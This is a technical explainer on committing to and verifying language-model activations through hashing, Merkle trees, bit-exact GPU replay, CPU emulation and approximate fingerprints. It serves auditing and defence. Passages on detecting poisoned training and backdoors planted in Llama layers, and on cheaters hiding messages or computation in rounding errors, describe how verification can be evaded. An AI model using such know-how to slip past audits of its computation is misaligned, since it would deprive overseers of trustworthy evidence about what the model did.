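Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with AFTUNE, using blocks of four layers and eight steps, took 21% longer and required 146.2 GB of storage per 2,048 training samples. Most of the delay comes from hashing, because training stops until the hashes are done. Checking one block in the TEE took 48.2 seconds, after up to 15.1 seconds of preparation.

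The figures for answering requests are closer to what an interpretability commitment would need:

| Model | Layers per block | Added latency | Stored per request | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 14% | 3.75 MB | 6.3 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4% | 0.84 MB | 12.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 15% | 3.16 MB | 17.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 7% | 0.88 MB | 27.0 s |

In these tests the provider stored activations only at every fourth block edge. Judging by the Llama figures, at 8,192 bytes per token per edge, the requests were probably about 50 tokens long, so a long transcript would take much more space.

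Jin and colleagues calculated the detection rates from a formula instead of measuring them in attacks. If a provider skips half of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks detects it 99.3% of the time. Replacing every layer during a single step is harder to detect. Checking 20% of the blocks finds it in 87.3% of cases with four-layer blocks and 98.0% with two-layer blocks. If the provider alters 10% of the weights, the change can fit into one four-layer block at one step, in which case checking half the blocks finds it half the time.

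The customer can improve detection by choosing which blocks to check according to the attack. If 10% of the training samples are poisoned, checking 20% of the blocks uniformly at random detects the poisoning 35.9% of the time. Concentrating on the blocks that receive the training data raises the detection rate to 97.8% with a sampling rate of 10%, though the 97.8% figure fits the paper's formula only if the customer checks about 85% of those input blocks.

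These rates assume that checking a bad block always reveals it. To test this, the researchers planted backdoors in layers 7 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B with two published methods, BadEdit and Concept-ROT. The outputs of the affected blocks differed widely from the clean outputs. Subtler changes to activations can be harder to detect. Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit floats for checking inference because bf16 rounding errors are large enough to hide an attack.

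### The check when the verifier has the weights

No TEE is necessary if the model is open or the laboratory trusts the outsider with the weights. If the activations are also byte-stable, the verifier can compare hashes directly and needs no tolerance. The recomputation check then has five steps:

1. The verifier obtains the weights in the number format the laboratory used, the exact tokens, the salts or the seed that generates them, the encoding rules and the hook code. It checks the weights against the model identifier that the laboratory published with the root.
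2. The verifier reproduces the conditions of the run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists the GPU model, the software versions and any custom kernels, the way the work was split across GPUs, and the batch size at each pass through the model.
3. The verifier runs the model and captures the same tensors. For a transcript, it feeds in the recorded reply instead of sampling a new one, and processes the reply one token at a time if the original run did.
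4. The verifier encodes each captured value, hashes it together with its label and the laboratory's salt, and builds the tree.
5. The verifier compares its root with the published one.

If the roots are equal, every vector, label and salt in the two trees is equal, unless somebody has found a hash collision. For a 262 MB trace, the laboratory had to send about 1 MB of salts, or the 32-byte seed, and none of the activations.

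The verifier can also check a single token this way. The laboratory sends that leaf's salt and the ten sibling hashes, 352 bytes in all (plus 32 if the root has a salt). The verifier computes the vector itself, hashes it with the salt and uses the sibling hashes to recompute the root. The laboratory doesn't have to send the vector, because a wrong one could not produce the published root. Checking one token reduces the data sent but not the computation, because the verifier should still rerun the full transcript. Cutting off the later tokens may change the rounding.

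Cankaya suggests an even smaller commitment, a hash of one tensor deep in the network, such as the last layer's vector for the last token of a long sequence. Nearly everything upstream feeds into that vector, so its hash acts as a fingerprint of the whole run. A verifier who reproduces the hash can read the layer-20 vectors from their own rerun. But if the hashes don't match, the verifier can't tell from them where the runs diverged.

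### Walking down the tree

A Merkle tree lets the verifier locate a mismatch. The toy tree from earlier has pieces 12, 7, 30 and 5 and the published root 49. If the verifier's rerun produces 12, 7, 32 and 5, its third leaf is 31 instead of 8, the node above that leaf is 77 instead of 89, and the root is 13 instead of 49.

The verifier asks for the two hashes below the published root, and the prover sends 61 and 89. These combine to 49, so the verifier knows that they belong to the committed tree. Its own hashes are 61 and 77, so only the right half differs. It then asks for the two hashes below 89 and receives 8 and 42, which combine to 89. Its own are 31 and 42, so the third piece differs. The prover can now open that piece, and the verifier sees a value of 30 where its own is 32.

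The prover sends two hashes at each level, so the search takes ten rounds and 640 bytes in a tree with 1,024 leaves, and 15 rounds and 960 bytes for the 32,768 leaves of a 32-layer trace. If the two sides disagree at both children, the verifier goes left, and so finds the first differing leaf. Finding that leaf is useful only if every vector comes after the vectors it depends on. Sorting by layer and then by token works, as does sorting by token and then by layer. With either order, every recorded vector that fed into the first differing one is known to agree.

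*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of search to settle disputes. A client gives the same training job to several providers, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The providers first send hashes of a few checkpoints. The referee picks the interval where the hashes first differ, and the providers rerun it with more frequent checkpoints, repeating the process until one training step remains. With 20 checkpoints per round, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training. Because the lists of hashes are so short, the providers send them whole, which is quicker than a binary search.

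The referee then looks for the first differing operator inside that step, such as one matrix multiplication. The checkpoint hash is the root of a Merkle tree with one leaf per operator, and each leaf covers the operator's type, its connections and the hashes of its input and output tensors. This makes it possible to tell several kinds of disagreement apart:

- If the operator or its connections differ, one provider has built the wrong model, and the referee can look up the correct structure.
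- If an input hash differs, the referee traces that input back to the starting checkpoint or to the earlier operator that produced it. The providers have already agreed on both, so only one of the two hashes can be right.
- If only an output hash differs, the referee has to run the operator itself.

An honest provider always wins such a dispute, as long as honest runs produce identical bytes. If all the providers are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result.

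A laboratory could adopt the leaf format for its activations. If the leaf for layer 20 holds a hash of the layer's input as well as its output, a verifier can tell as soon as the prover opens it whether a mismatch began with the input or inside the layer, which the output alone can't show.

*Agatha* (2021), an earlier system, finds the disputed operation and then searches a second tree inside it, down to a single multiplication. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the search to runs that agree only approximately. In each round, the party defending the result splits the remaining operators into several groups, and the challenger picks the first group whose output deviates by more than an allowed amount. With eight groups per round, four rounds are enough to find one operator among 4,096.

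### What the first difference says about the cause

If the first mismatch is at layer 20, the verifier knows that both runs had the same bytes at layer 19. The difference at layer 20 could come from different weights in that layer, a steering vector that someone forgot to switch off, a different GPU kernel or a forged tensor, and the verifier can't tell which from the hashes alone.

Cankaya ran layer 20 of Qwen3-4B with two sets of NVIDIA matrix routines, CUTLASS and cuBLAS, which do the same calculation but can add the numbers in different orders. On an H100 GPU with 256 tokens, the two versions agreed exactly until the layer's last matrix multiplication, where 0.47% of the numbers differed. On an L40 with the same number of tokens, about 37% of the numbers already differed at the layer's first feed-forward multiplications. With 8,000 tokens, the two versions matched until the last multiplication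 on the L40 and throughout the layer on the H100. The location of the first difference thus depended on the GPU and the length of the input, although the model was the same and nobody had tampered with anything.

Later operations can also remove differences. In the H100 run, adding the result to the residual stream and rounding it removed most of them, so only 0.09% of the numbers still differed at the end of the layer, or about two of the 2,560 numbers per token. Rounding could remove all of them for some tokens. Matching bytes at a recorded point are therefore strong evidence that the values there are right, but they don't prove that both runs performed every earlier operation in the same way.

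The vectors that enter the first layer are usually copies of rows in the vocabulary table, so a mismatch there points to different tokens, a different table or an encoding error, and probably not to rounding. If every leaf differs, wrong salts or the wrong byte order are plausible causes. Activations from a later training snapshot would probably differ from the first few layers onward, unless the laboratory had trained only the later layers.

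The verifier can test for a hook in the wrong place. It takes its own vector from layer 21, hashes it with the label and salt that the laboratory used for layer 20, and compares the result with the laboratory's leaf. A match shows that the laboratory captured layer 21 and labelled it as layer 20. The same test works for token positions that are off by one.

After the first difference, most later leaves also differ, which can hide a second problem. For example, a harmless rounding difference at layer 3 would change nearly every later hash, so a forged tensor at layer 25 would not stand out. The verifier can instead ask the laboratory to open the committed layer-24 tensor, run layer 25 on it and compare the outputs. AFTUNE checks every block this way, starting from the block's recorded input, so errors from earlier blocks don't carry over.

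### Comparing two runs

Many interpretability experiments compare two runs. If a researcher steers a model at layer 20 and changes nothing else, the vectors for the prompt should be identical up to layer 19 and differ afterwards. A reader can't check this from the commitments if each run uses fresh salts, because the two roots and all the leaves differ even where the activations are the same. Different salted roots are therefore not evidence of different activations, and an auditor who repeats the run with fresh salts won't get the published root either.

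The laboratory can give an auditor the salts for both runs. The auditor also needs the vectors, either from the laboratory or from a rerun, to hash with each set of salts. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, uses the same mechanism for digital credentials, where salted digests replace the data until the holder discloses it.

If the auditor should not see the vectors, the laboratory can put a plain hash of the tensor inside each salted leaf:

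leaf = H(leaf tag ‖ address ‖ salt ‖ H(Enc(*v*)))

For each run, the laboratory shows the auditor the inner hash, the salt and the path to the root. Equal inner hashes mean equal tensors. With one leaf per layer, the inner hashes for 19 layers take up 608 bytes per run. The leaf is still binding, because the inner hash covers the complete tensor. But the inner hash has no salt of its own, so the auditor could use it to test guesses about the prompt. For this reason, the laboratory should not publish it.

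The laboratory could also use the same salts for both runs, so that equal tensors have equal leaves. It would have to move the run's label from the leaves to the root, since different labels would make the leaves differ. Anyone with both lists of leaf hashes could then see that the runs first differ at layer 20. The laboratory may want to demonstrate this, but reused salts also reveal every other match. If two snapshots of a model process the same prompt and agree up to layer 12, the public learns that the laboratory changed only the later layers. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, a guide to implementing the credential standard, requires random salts of at least 128 bits and forbids reuse. This is a good default for activations, with exceptions only for pairs of runs that the laboratory intends to compare in public.

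### How many checks are enough?

If a fraction *p* of a laboratory's records is false, a randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent checks find at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya applies this to a company that reports its AI workloads to an inspector and misreports one record in a thousand. With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 3,200, the inspector detects the misreporting with a probability of about 0.96. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than *k*. Cankaya estimates that three server CPUs could do the raw arithmetic in a day for sequences of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Cankaya also estimates that imitating the GPU's exact rounding would take at least ten times as much computation.

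The formula works well for a laboratory that publishes thousands of results. If 5% of its reported feature activations are false, checking 60 at random will find at least one false activation about 95% of the time.

Opening random leaves works badly for detecting a single altered vector. If one leaf among 1,024 is false, ten random openings have about a 1% chance (10/1,024) of including it. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to open 973 leaves, almost the entire tree, and recompute the vector for each one. With only one false leaf, the number of openings needed for a given chance of detection grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

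A claim about one feature at one token concerns a single known leaf, which the verifier should check first instead of relying on a random sample to include it. Random checks are more useful for the other leaves, for example when a laboratory says that the feature was inactive at the other 999 tokens. Ten checks would most likely miss a single false value among those, so the verifier would do better to rerun the whole transcript, which produces all 1,000 vectors anyway.

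## When repeated runs give identical bytes

A verifier can compare hashes only if an honest rerun produces exactly the same bytes as the original run. GPUs have a reputation for not repeating runs exactly, since a commercial model may answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling switched off. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested whether these differences are really random. The motive was arms control, because a dishonest country can hide messages or unreported computation in the rounding errors if inspectors have to accept approximate matches. Cankaya found that, with one exception, the same type of GPU repeats a run exactly when the software and batch size are also the same.

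### Why the order of addition matters

A bf16 number has 8 bits of precision, so between 256 and 512 the format can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The stored bytes are 43 80 and 43 81, so the hashes don't match.

GPUs run into this problem because they split long sums between many cores. Suppose a GPU has to add 256, 1, 1 and 1. A single core working from left to right gets 256. Two cores that add one pair each get 256 and 2, which makes 258. The exact sum is 259, which would round to 260. All three answers are defensible, and none involves a hardware malfunction. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random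 orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

Real kernels usually keep the running total as a 32-bit float, which has 24 bits of precision, and round to bf16 only when they store the result. With a 32-bit total, 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in any order. The order still matters occasionally. The final rounding removes most small differences, but a few change which bf16 value the total rounds to. For example, if one order gives exactly 257 and another gives 257.00003, the next 32-bit float, the first total rounds to 256 and the second to 258.

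### Random and repeatable differences

Some GPU kernels let many cores add to the same total in whatever order they finish. These *atomic additions* are nondeterministic because the order depends on factors such as memory delays, clock speed and temperature. The same kernel can give different bytes for the same data on the same GPU, and recording the settings would not help a verifier reproduce them.

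Thinking Machines Lab argues that atomic additions have little to do with why commercial models' answers vary, because a language model's forward pass (the computation from input to output) usually doesn't contain any. There is often enough work to give each core its own sums. When several cores share a sum, the software can combine their partial results in a fixed order. As a demonstration, the lab multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time.

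The answers vary because of the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. In another test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, once alone and once as the first row of a batch of 2,048. The largest difference between the two results was about 1,669. The rounding errors are unusually large here because the inputs range from −1,000 to 1,000 and their products largely cancel. Each version gives the same result every time it runs, so the difference isn't random. With 2,048 rows, every core has its own sums, but with one row most cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several of them, as in the two-core example above.

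Users can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment, so the result looks random to them. The server would repeat it exactly if it received the same batch again.

Software that avoids this dependence is *batch-invariant*. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) formally defines this as producing the same output bits for an input, on fixed hardware and software, regardless of the batch size, the input's neighbours or its position in the batch. A program can meet part of this definition. According to Thinking Machines Lab, most matrix multiplication libraries give a row the same result wherever it sits in the batch, but that result can change with the batch size.

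*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found the same pattern in models that turn text into vectors for search. Repeated runs in PyTorch gave identical results, but the results changed with batch size, by about 10⁻⁷ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻⁴ with 16-bit numbers on a GPU. In ONNX Runtime, the results did not depend on batch size on one x86 machine but differed slightly on ARM processors.

### Cankaya's tests

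Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud providers and ran two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, unmodified and with no special settings to make them deterministic. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. To compare text generation under different conditions, Cankaya fed in the same recorded tokens each time, so that one early change of wording could not alter everything after it. Cankaya measured the distance between the numbers from the two runs, with zero meaning they were identical.

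The distance was zero whenever runs matched on the conditions of the recomputation check (GPU type, software, division of work between GPUs and batch size) and on quantization, the compact number format of the weights, and the kernel that handles it. Different physical cards of the same type also matched. In one test, Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPU products and compared the *hidden states*, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Two versions of the A100 matched exactly, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The distance was 0.526 between the A100 and the H100, and 0.496 between the A100 and the A40. NVIDIA sells both the A100 and the A40 as part of its Ampere generation, so a laboratory needs to record more than "Ampere".

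Versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for GPU programming, gave identical hidden states in all 29 layers that Cankaya sampled. Between versions 11.8 and 12.1 (12.0 in a footnote), however, the hidden states diverged by 1–5%, which Cankaya attributes to changes in how NVIDIA's matrix library selects kernels. A laboratory that committed to activations under the older version and updated before an audit would fail every hash comparison, even though neither version is wrong.

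When the model read a whole prompt at once, adding other inputs to the batch usually changed the result for short prompts, but beyond about 4,000 tokens the batch size no longer mattered. A long prompt provides enough work by itself that the software uses the same kernels whatever the batch size. When the model generated text one token at a time, some adjacent batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave identical results, but fewer did as the text grew longer.

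The content of the other requests never affected the results in these tests. A verifier could therefore rerun a customer's request next to filler text of the same length, without seeing what the other customers wrote. This doesn't work with every number format. Some 8-bit formats use one scale for the whole batch and set it according to the largest value, so one request with a large value changes the rounding for all the others. *Signed but Steerable* measured changes of up to 0.03 from this effect.

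Repeated runs differed only with a few kernels that unpack compressed integer weights. Qwen3-8B gave identical results in the 4-bit format AWQ, and in another 4-bit format, GPTQ, when it ran with a kernel called Marlin. With Marlin switched off, vLLM fell back on a kernel that uses atomic additions, and repeated runs diverged. A laboratory could restore identical bytes in this case by changing one setting. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large mixture-of-experts model, failed to repeat for a similar reason. Other mixture-of-experts models, such as GLM-4.6, gave identical results even with about 120,000 tokens of context.

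### A GPU imitated on a CPU

A verifier may not have the right GPU. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that predicts every bit of a GPU's results on an ordinary CPU. This requires much more than doing the additions in the right order:

- *Matrix hardware.* In each step, an A100 adds eight products to a running total. It lines all of them up with the largest number and cuts off the bits that fall outside a 26-bit window. Other GPU types add in different groupings, so the emulator needs a profile for each.
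- *Special functions.* GPUs approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with built-in tables. Cankaya tried every possible 32-bit input to the exponential instruction and stored the answers in a 4 GB table.
- *Compiler changes.* A compiler can merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. The emulator has to round in the same places.
- *Kernel selection.* NVIDIA doesn't publish how its cuBLAS library picks a kernel. Cankaya used the library's own query functions to build a catalogue of its choices for each GPU type and matrix shape.

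Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. In one attention block with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The feed-forward block, the other main part of a layer, also matched on four types of GPU with the CUTLASS routines. With cuBLAS on an H100, the emulator got 37.9% of the numbers in one multiplication wrong for a 100-token sequence, because cuBLAS used a proprietary kernel. It made no errors at 250 tokens or more.

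Cankaya also emulated the complete model on an A100, but only for sequences of 32 and 250 tokens. For transcripts with thousands of tokens, the evidence comes from individual blocks. This evidence is encouraging because a full run is a chain of such blocks, but a single wrong bit early in the chain could change most of the later hashes. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which most leading laboratories use, or chips from other manufacturers.

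*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reproduces NVIDIA matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU, for both training and inference. In an earlier scheme, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the company that trains a model sends the auditor a log of its rounding decisions, so the auditor can repeat the training without differences in GPU rounding changing the result.

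Emulation seems especially useful for old commitments. In ten years, an auditor may struggle to find a working A100 with the right drivers. With an emulator, the auditor would need only the weights, the salts and an accurate description of the original run.

### Removing the dependence on batch size

Another approach is to change the software so that batch size doesn't affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab notes that only three kinds of operation in a language model add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. It replaced the kernels for all three with versions that add in a fixed order. Fixing the order rules out some ways of keeping a GPU busy, such as splitting one sum between idle cores when the batch is small.

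Estimates of the slowdown vary. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that a task took 42 seconds with the new kernels instead of 26, or about 62% longer. Cankaya estimates that throughput falls by roughly 20%. The two figures may be for different workloads. SGLang, another popular inference engine, has adopted the approach for its deterministic mode, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains.

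*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its own models, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference. DeepSeek wrote two kernels for attention. One handles a whole sequence on a single core, which is efficient when there are many sequences. The other spreads a sequence over several cores to finish the last few sequences quickly, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first, so the results are identical. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS throughout. It calls the overhead minimal but doesn't give a percentage.

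Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the engine's choice of kernel depends on the batch. Their system finds the few values that influence this choice and fixes them before the server starts (six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B). The time per generated token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM. The highest of those figures come from overloaded servers with growing queues. When Xin and colleagues repeated two cases without the overload, the built-in modes still took at least twice as long as Detent.

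The tests also show how much the batch can affect a model's answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. With standard SGLang, the wording of 790 solutions and 33 final answers changed with the load. With Detent, the text changed only when the researchers changed the fixed values.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even if only a few need to be repeatable. Their system generates text with the normal kernels, checks the requests that need to be repeatable using a fixed order of addition, and redoes any tokens that don't match. But when Xin and colleagues compared LLM-42 with Detent on live traffic, LLM-42 was 15–20% slower even when only 2% of its requests had to be repeatable, while Detent made all requests repeatable.

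The slowdown matters to a company that serves millions of users, but much less for an interpretability result. The laboratory can run each transcript separately, with a batch size of one, and record the batch size. Even if a deterministic mode were ten times slower, a hundred transcripts would take little extra computing time. Batch-invariant kernels become valuable if a laboratory wants to commit to activations from live conversations, for example to show what a probe detected while users were talking to the model.

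### What to record with the root

The first five rows of this table follow Cankaya's list of what a verifier needs to know. The other rows matter when the original run reused cached work or when researchers captured activations from it.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact GPU model | The A100 and A40 give different results, though both are Ampere GPUs |
| Weights, in the number format of the run | Number formats had the largest effect in Cankaya's tests |
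| Software versions, attention method and custom kernels | Hidden states diverged by 1–5% between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1 |
| Division of work between GPUs | Splitting layers between GPUs can change the order of addition, but giving each GPU whole layers does not |
| Batch size at every pass | It can change which kernels run |
| Tokens processed together, and any reuse of cached results | Attention groups its sums differently |
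| Capture method and interventions | They can change which kernels run |

The sixth row is easy to overlook. In an example from Xin and colleagues, a model reads 100 tokens at once and then generates 50 more. Attention may group its sums differently than if the model had read the same 150 tokens at once. Servers also save the attention keys and values for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for later requests, which can have a similar effect. If a batch mixes requests still being read with others already generating text, Cankaya's list also requires the stage and length of each request.

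This record takes up very little space. Batch size is the only one of Cankaya's five items that changes during a run, and storing it at two bytes per generated token takes 2,000 bytes for a 1,000-token reply. The laboratory should commit to the record together with the activations. Otherwise it could answer any failed check by claiming that the batch had been a different size. Batch sizes reveal how busy a server was, so the laboratory might prefer to put them in a salted leaf instead of publishing them.

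If the batch sizes are missing, the verifier may be able to recover them from a tree with one leaf per token. Suppose the batch never held more than 64 requests. The verifier tries each possible size for the first generated token until the leaf matches, then does the same for each later token. For 1,000 tokens, this takes at most 64,000 attempts if each match settles the batch size for that token. If two sizes give the same leaf, the verifier may have to go back and try the other one. With only a hash of the final tensor, the verifier would have to guess all 1,000 batch sizes at once.

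### Capturing activations can change the run

Cankaya's vLLM tests compared only log-probabilities, the model's scores for possible next tokens, because vLLM's public interface doesn't expose internal tensors. The hidden states came from the Transformers library. Identical log-probabilities make it likely that vLLM's hidden states were also identical, but this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison because rounding can erase small differences.

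Researchers can attach hooks to the model inside vLLM, but Cankaya warns that these are fragile and may break with a new version. They are also incompatible with *CUDA graphs*, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that run without returning to Python between steps. Hooks are Python functions, so they do not run during these sequences. If several GPUs share each layer, a hook may also receive only one GPU's part of a tensor.

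Copying a tensor doesn't change the numbers in it. The changes that make copying possible, however, might affect the rest of the run in at least two ways:

- *Switching off CUDA graphs* can change the effective batch size. Engines usually record graphs for a fixed list of sizes and pad smaller batches, so a batch of 5 might run as 8 with graphs and as 5 without them.
- *Separating merged operations* can add a rounding step. A merged kernel may pass a 32-bit value straight to the next operation, whereas a hook between the two needs a stored tensor, typically in bf16.

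Cankaya's Transformers tests show that a run with captured hidden states can be repeated exactly, but not that it matches a run without capture. A laboratory can check whether the two match by running the same input with and without hooks and comparing the final log-probabilities bit for bit. If the log-probabilities are identical, the hooks probably had no effect. If they differ, the activations are still genuine and the commitment still works, but the activations come from a slightly different run from the one that produced the original output.

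That distinction already applies to much interpretability work. Researchers often capture activations by feeding a finished transcript back through the model, rather than while the model is writing. In reinforcement learning, a training program similarly recomputes the probabilities of tokens that a serving program generated. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard software, only 1.0–47.7% of tokens had identical log-probabilities in both programs. A root over replayed activations therefore supports a claim about the replay. The difference is unlikely to matter for a strongly active feature, but the laboratory should say which run it committed to.

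A steering experiment may include a control run that uses the same hook with the steering strength set to zero. Adding zero can turn −0 into 0, so the control's hashes may differ from those of an ordinary run. Rounding can also change the text that a steered model generates. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought. The laboratory should commit to the generated tokens as well, because the verifier needs them for the rerun.

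Some interpretability methods use gradients to estimate how much each activation influenced the output. Gradients require a backward pass, where atomic additions are more common. FlashAttention-3, a popular attention kernel, uses them in parts of its backward pass. *DeepSeek-V4* describes one deterministic alternative, in which each core adds into its own buffer and the software then combines the buffers in a fixed order. Cankaya tested only forward passes, so the results don't show that gradients are byte-stable.

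### Can one component ruin the replay?

Critics of exact replay argue that it depends on the whole software stack. The model code, the maths libraries, the communication between GPUs and every custom kernel have to behave identically in each run, and one nondeterministic component is enough to break the match. Much of this software is closed, so users can't fix it, and any update may change the results without warning. These critics therefore consider a demonstration with one model weak evidence that a company could maintain exact replay across all its systems for years.

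Cankaya's own results give this some support. A single vLLM setting made Qwen3-8B nondeterministic, a CUDA update changed the hidden states by 1–5%, and the emulator failed on short inputs because of one proprietary kernel.

One reply is that these failures are rare and easy to find. Anyone can run the same input twice and compare the hashes, and in Cankaya's tests the only source of true randomness was atomic additions in a few kernels. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* reports 10,000 runs with matching hashes, including runs on separate H100 machines and under heavy background load, with about 1.8% added latency. EigenCloud sells verifiable AI services, though, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

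Companies also have their own reasons to want determinism. DeepSeek uses it to track down hardware faults and sudden training failures. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, a reinforcement learning run with standard software collapsed, and its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. When the serving and training programs produced identical numbers, the reward reached 0.843. If results like this hold up, laboratories may adopt byte-stable software regardless of what auditors want.

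The objection is more serious the more a verifier wants to check. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* drafts a scheme to monitor AI computation under an agreement between rival countries. Under that scheme, replay would have to work across many models and machines, and frequent false alarms would give a cheater an easy excuse. By contrast, a laboratory that publishes one interpretability result can choose a suitable GPU, avoid kernels with atomic additions and keep a copy of the software.

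The laboratory can also rerun the transcript on a second machine, using the same salts, before publishing the root. If the two roots differ, it can fix the problem before it has committed to anything. If it can't, it will need a method of verifying inference that tolerates small differences, such as TOPLOC or DiFR.

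## Comparing activations that agree only approximately

An honest rerun on different hardware can produce activations that are almost the same as the committed ones but have different hashes. The verifier then has to compare the activations themselves, or summaries that change only slightly when the activations do, and decide how large a difference to accept.

### Why rounding before hashing fails

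Rounding off the unreliable digits and hashing the rest can fail. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* gives a counterexample. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 from left to right as 32-bit floats gives about 23.3828144. Adding 0.2 before the long number gives 23.3828125, which is about two millionths smaller.

Rounding both sums to a 16-bit format takes each to one of the two nearest available values, 23.375 and 23.390625. The boundary between these is 23.3828125. The first sum is just above the boundary and rounds up to 23.390625. The second is exactly on it, and the rule for ties rounds it down to 23.375. Rounding has made the difference about 8,000 times larger, and the hashes don't match.

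A coarser grid makes this rarer, but a vector contains thousands of numbers and a single mismatch changes the hash. If two honest runs differ by *d* at some number and the grid has steps of size *s*, a boundary falls between the two values with probability about *d*/*s*. If that probability is one in a thousand, the chance that all 4,096 numbers in a vector round the same way is 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or less than 2%. For 99% of honest vectors to match, the steps would have to be about 400,000 times as large as the differences. If the runs differ by 0.004, steps that large would be about 1,600 and would round nearly every activation to zero.

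The rounding log mentioned earlier solves this by showing the auditor which way to round near a boundary. But both parties have to compute in a more precise format than they need and round after each operation, so the laboratory would have to change how it runs the model.

### How TOPLOC builds a fingerprint

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, replace the exact hash with a compact fingerprint of the largest activations. The provider makes one fingerprint for every 32 generated tokens:

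1. It takes the last layer's vectors for the 32 tokens as one long list. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 numbers. It keeps the 128 with the largest absolute values, along with their positions.
2. It shortens the positions to fit into 16 bits by dividing them all by the same number and keeping the remainders. It chooses a divisor that gives 128 different remainders.
3. It reads the 16 bits of each bf16 value as an integer and finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value. The arithmetic uses remainders modulo a prime just below 65,536, so every coefficient fits into two bytes.
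4. It stores the 128 coefficients and the divisor, which take up 258 bytes.

The polynomial works as a lookup table that doesn't need to list the positions. Suppose the two largest activations are 20 at position 3 and 50 at position 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The line through both points is 48 + 58*x*, so the provider stores 48 and 58. At *x* = 3 the formula gives 222, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 101, and at *x* = 7 it gives 454, which leaves 50. At any other position the result is meaningless, such as 78 at *x* = 4.

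The verifier runs the model on the prompt and the reply, finds its own 128 largest activations and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It then compares each result with its own value in two parts. The exponent bits give the rough size of a number, and the seven fraction bits, or *mantissa*, give its place between one power of two and the next. The verifier rejects the fingerprint if any of these is true:

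- More than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- Among the values with matching exponents, the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average.
- Among the same values, the median difference is more than 8 steps.

The first rule has to be loose for two reasons. First, the 128th largest activation may differ between the two runs, and the polynomial then returns a meaningless value for the position that only the verifier picked. Second, nearly equal activations can have different exponents, as 1.9921875 and 2 do even though they are adjacent values in bf16.

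### Why the largest activations are the stable ones

The rounding error in a sum depends mainly on the size of the terms, and much less on the size of the result. Suppose an activation is the sum of many positive and negative terms with magnitudes around 100, and changing the order of addition shifts the total by 0.5. If the total is 250, the shift is 0.2%, so the exponent stays the same and the mantissa barely changes. If the terms nearly cancel and leave 0.3, the same shift could change the total to 0.8 or −0.2. The exponent changes in both cases, and the sign also changes in the second.

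Small activations often result from this kind of cancellation, so a verifier who compared all 131,072 exponents would see many harmless mismatches. A different model or prompt usually changes the large activations too, so the verifier can still detect a substitution from those.

### Test results and storage

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, INTELLECT-1-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs, using three attention implementations (FlashAttention 2, PyTorch's built-in attention and FlexAttention). TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or number format they tried and never rejected an honest run, even when the two sides used different GPUs or attention implementations. They caution that it may miss smaller changes, such as 8-bit formats, light fine-tuning or subtle edits to the prompt.

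Checking is also faster than generating, because the verifier already has the reply and can process all its tokens in one pass instead of one at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of such a pass at three to five times that of generation. A verifier that needs an exact match may have to give up this speed, since processing the tokens together can change the rounding.

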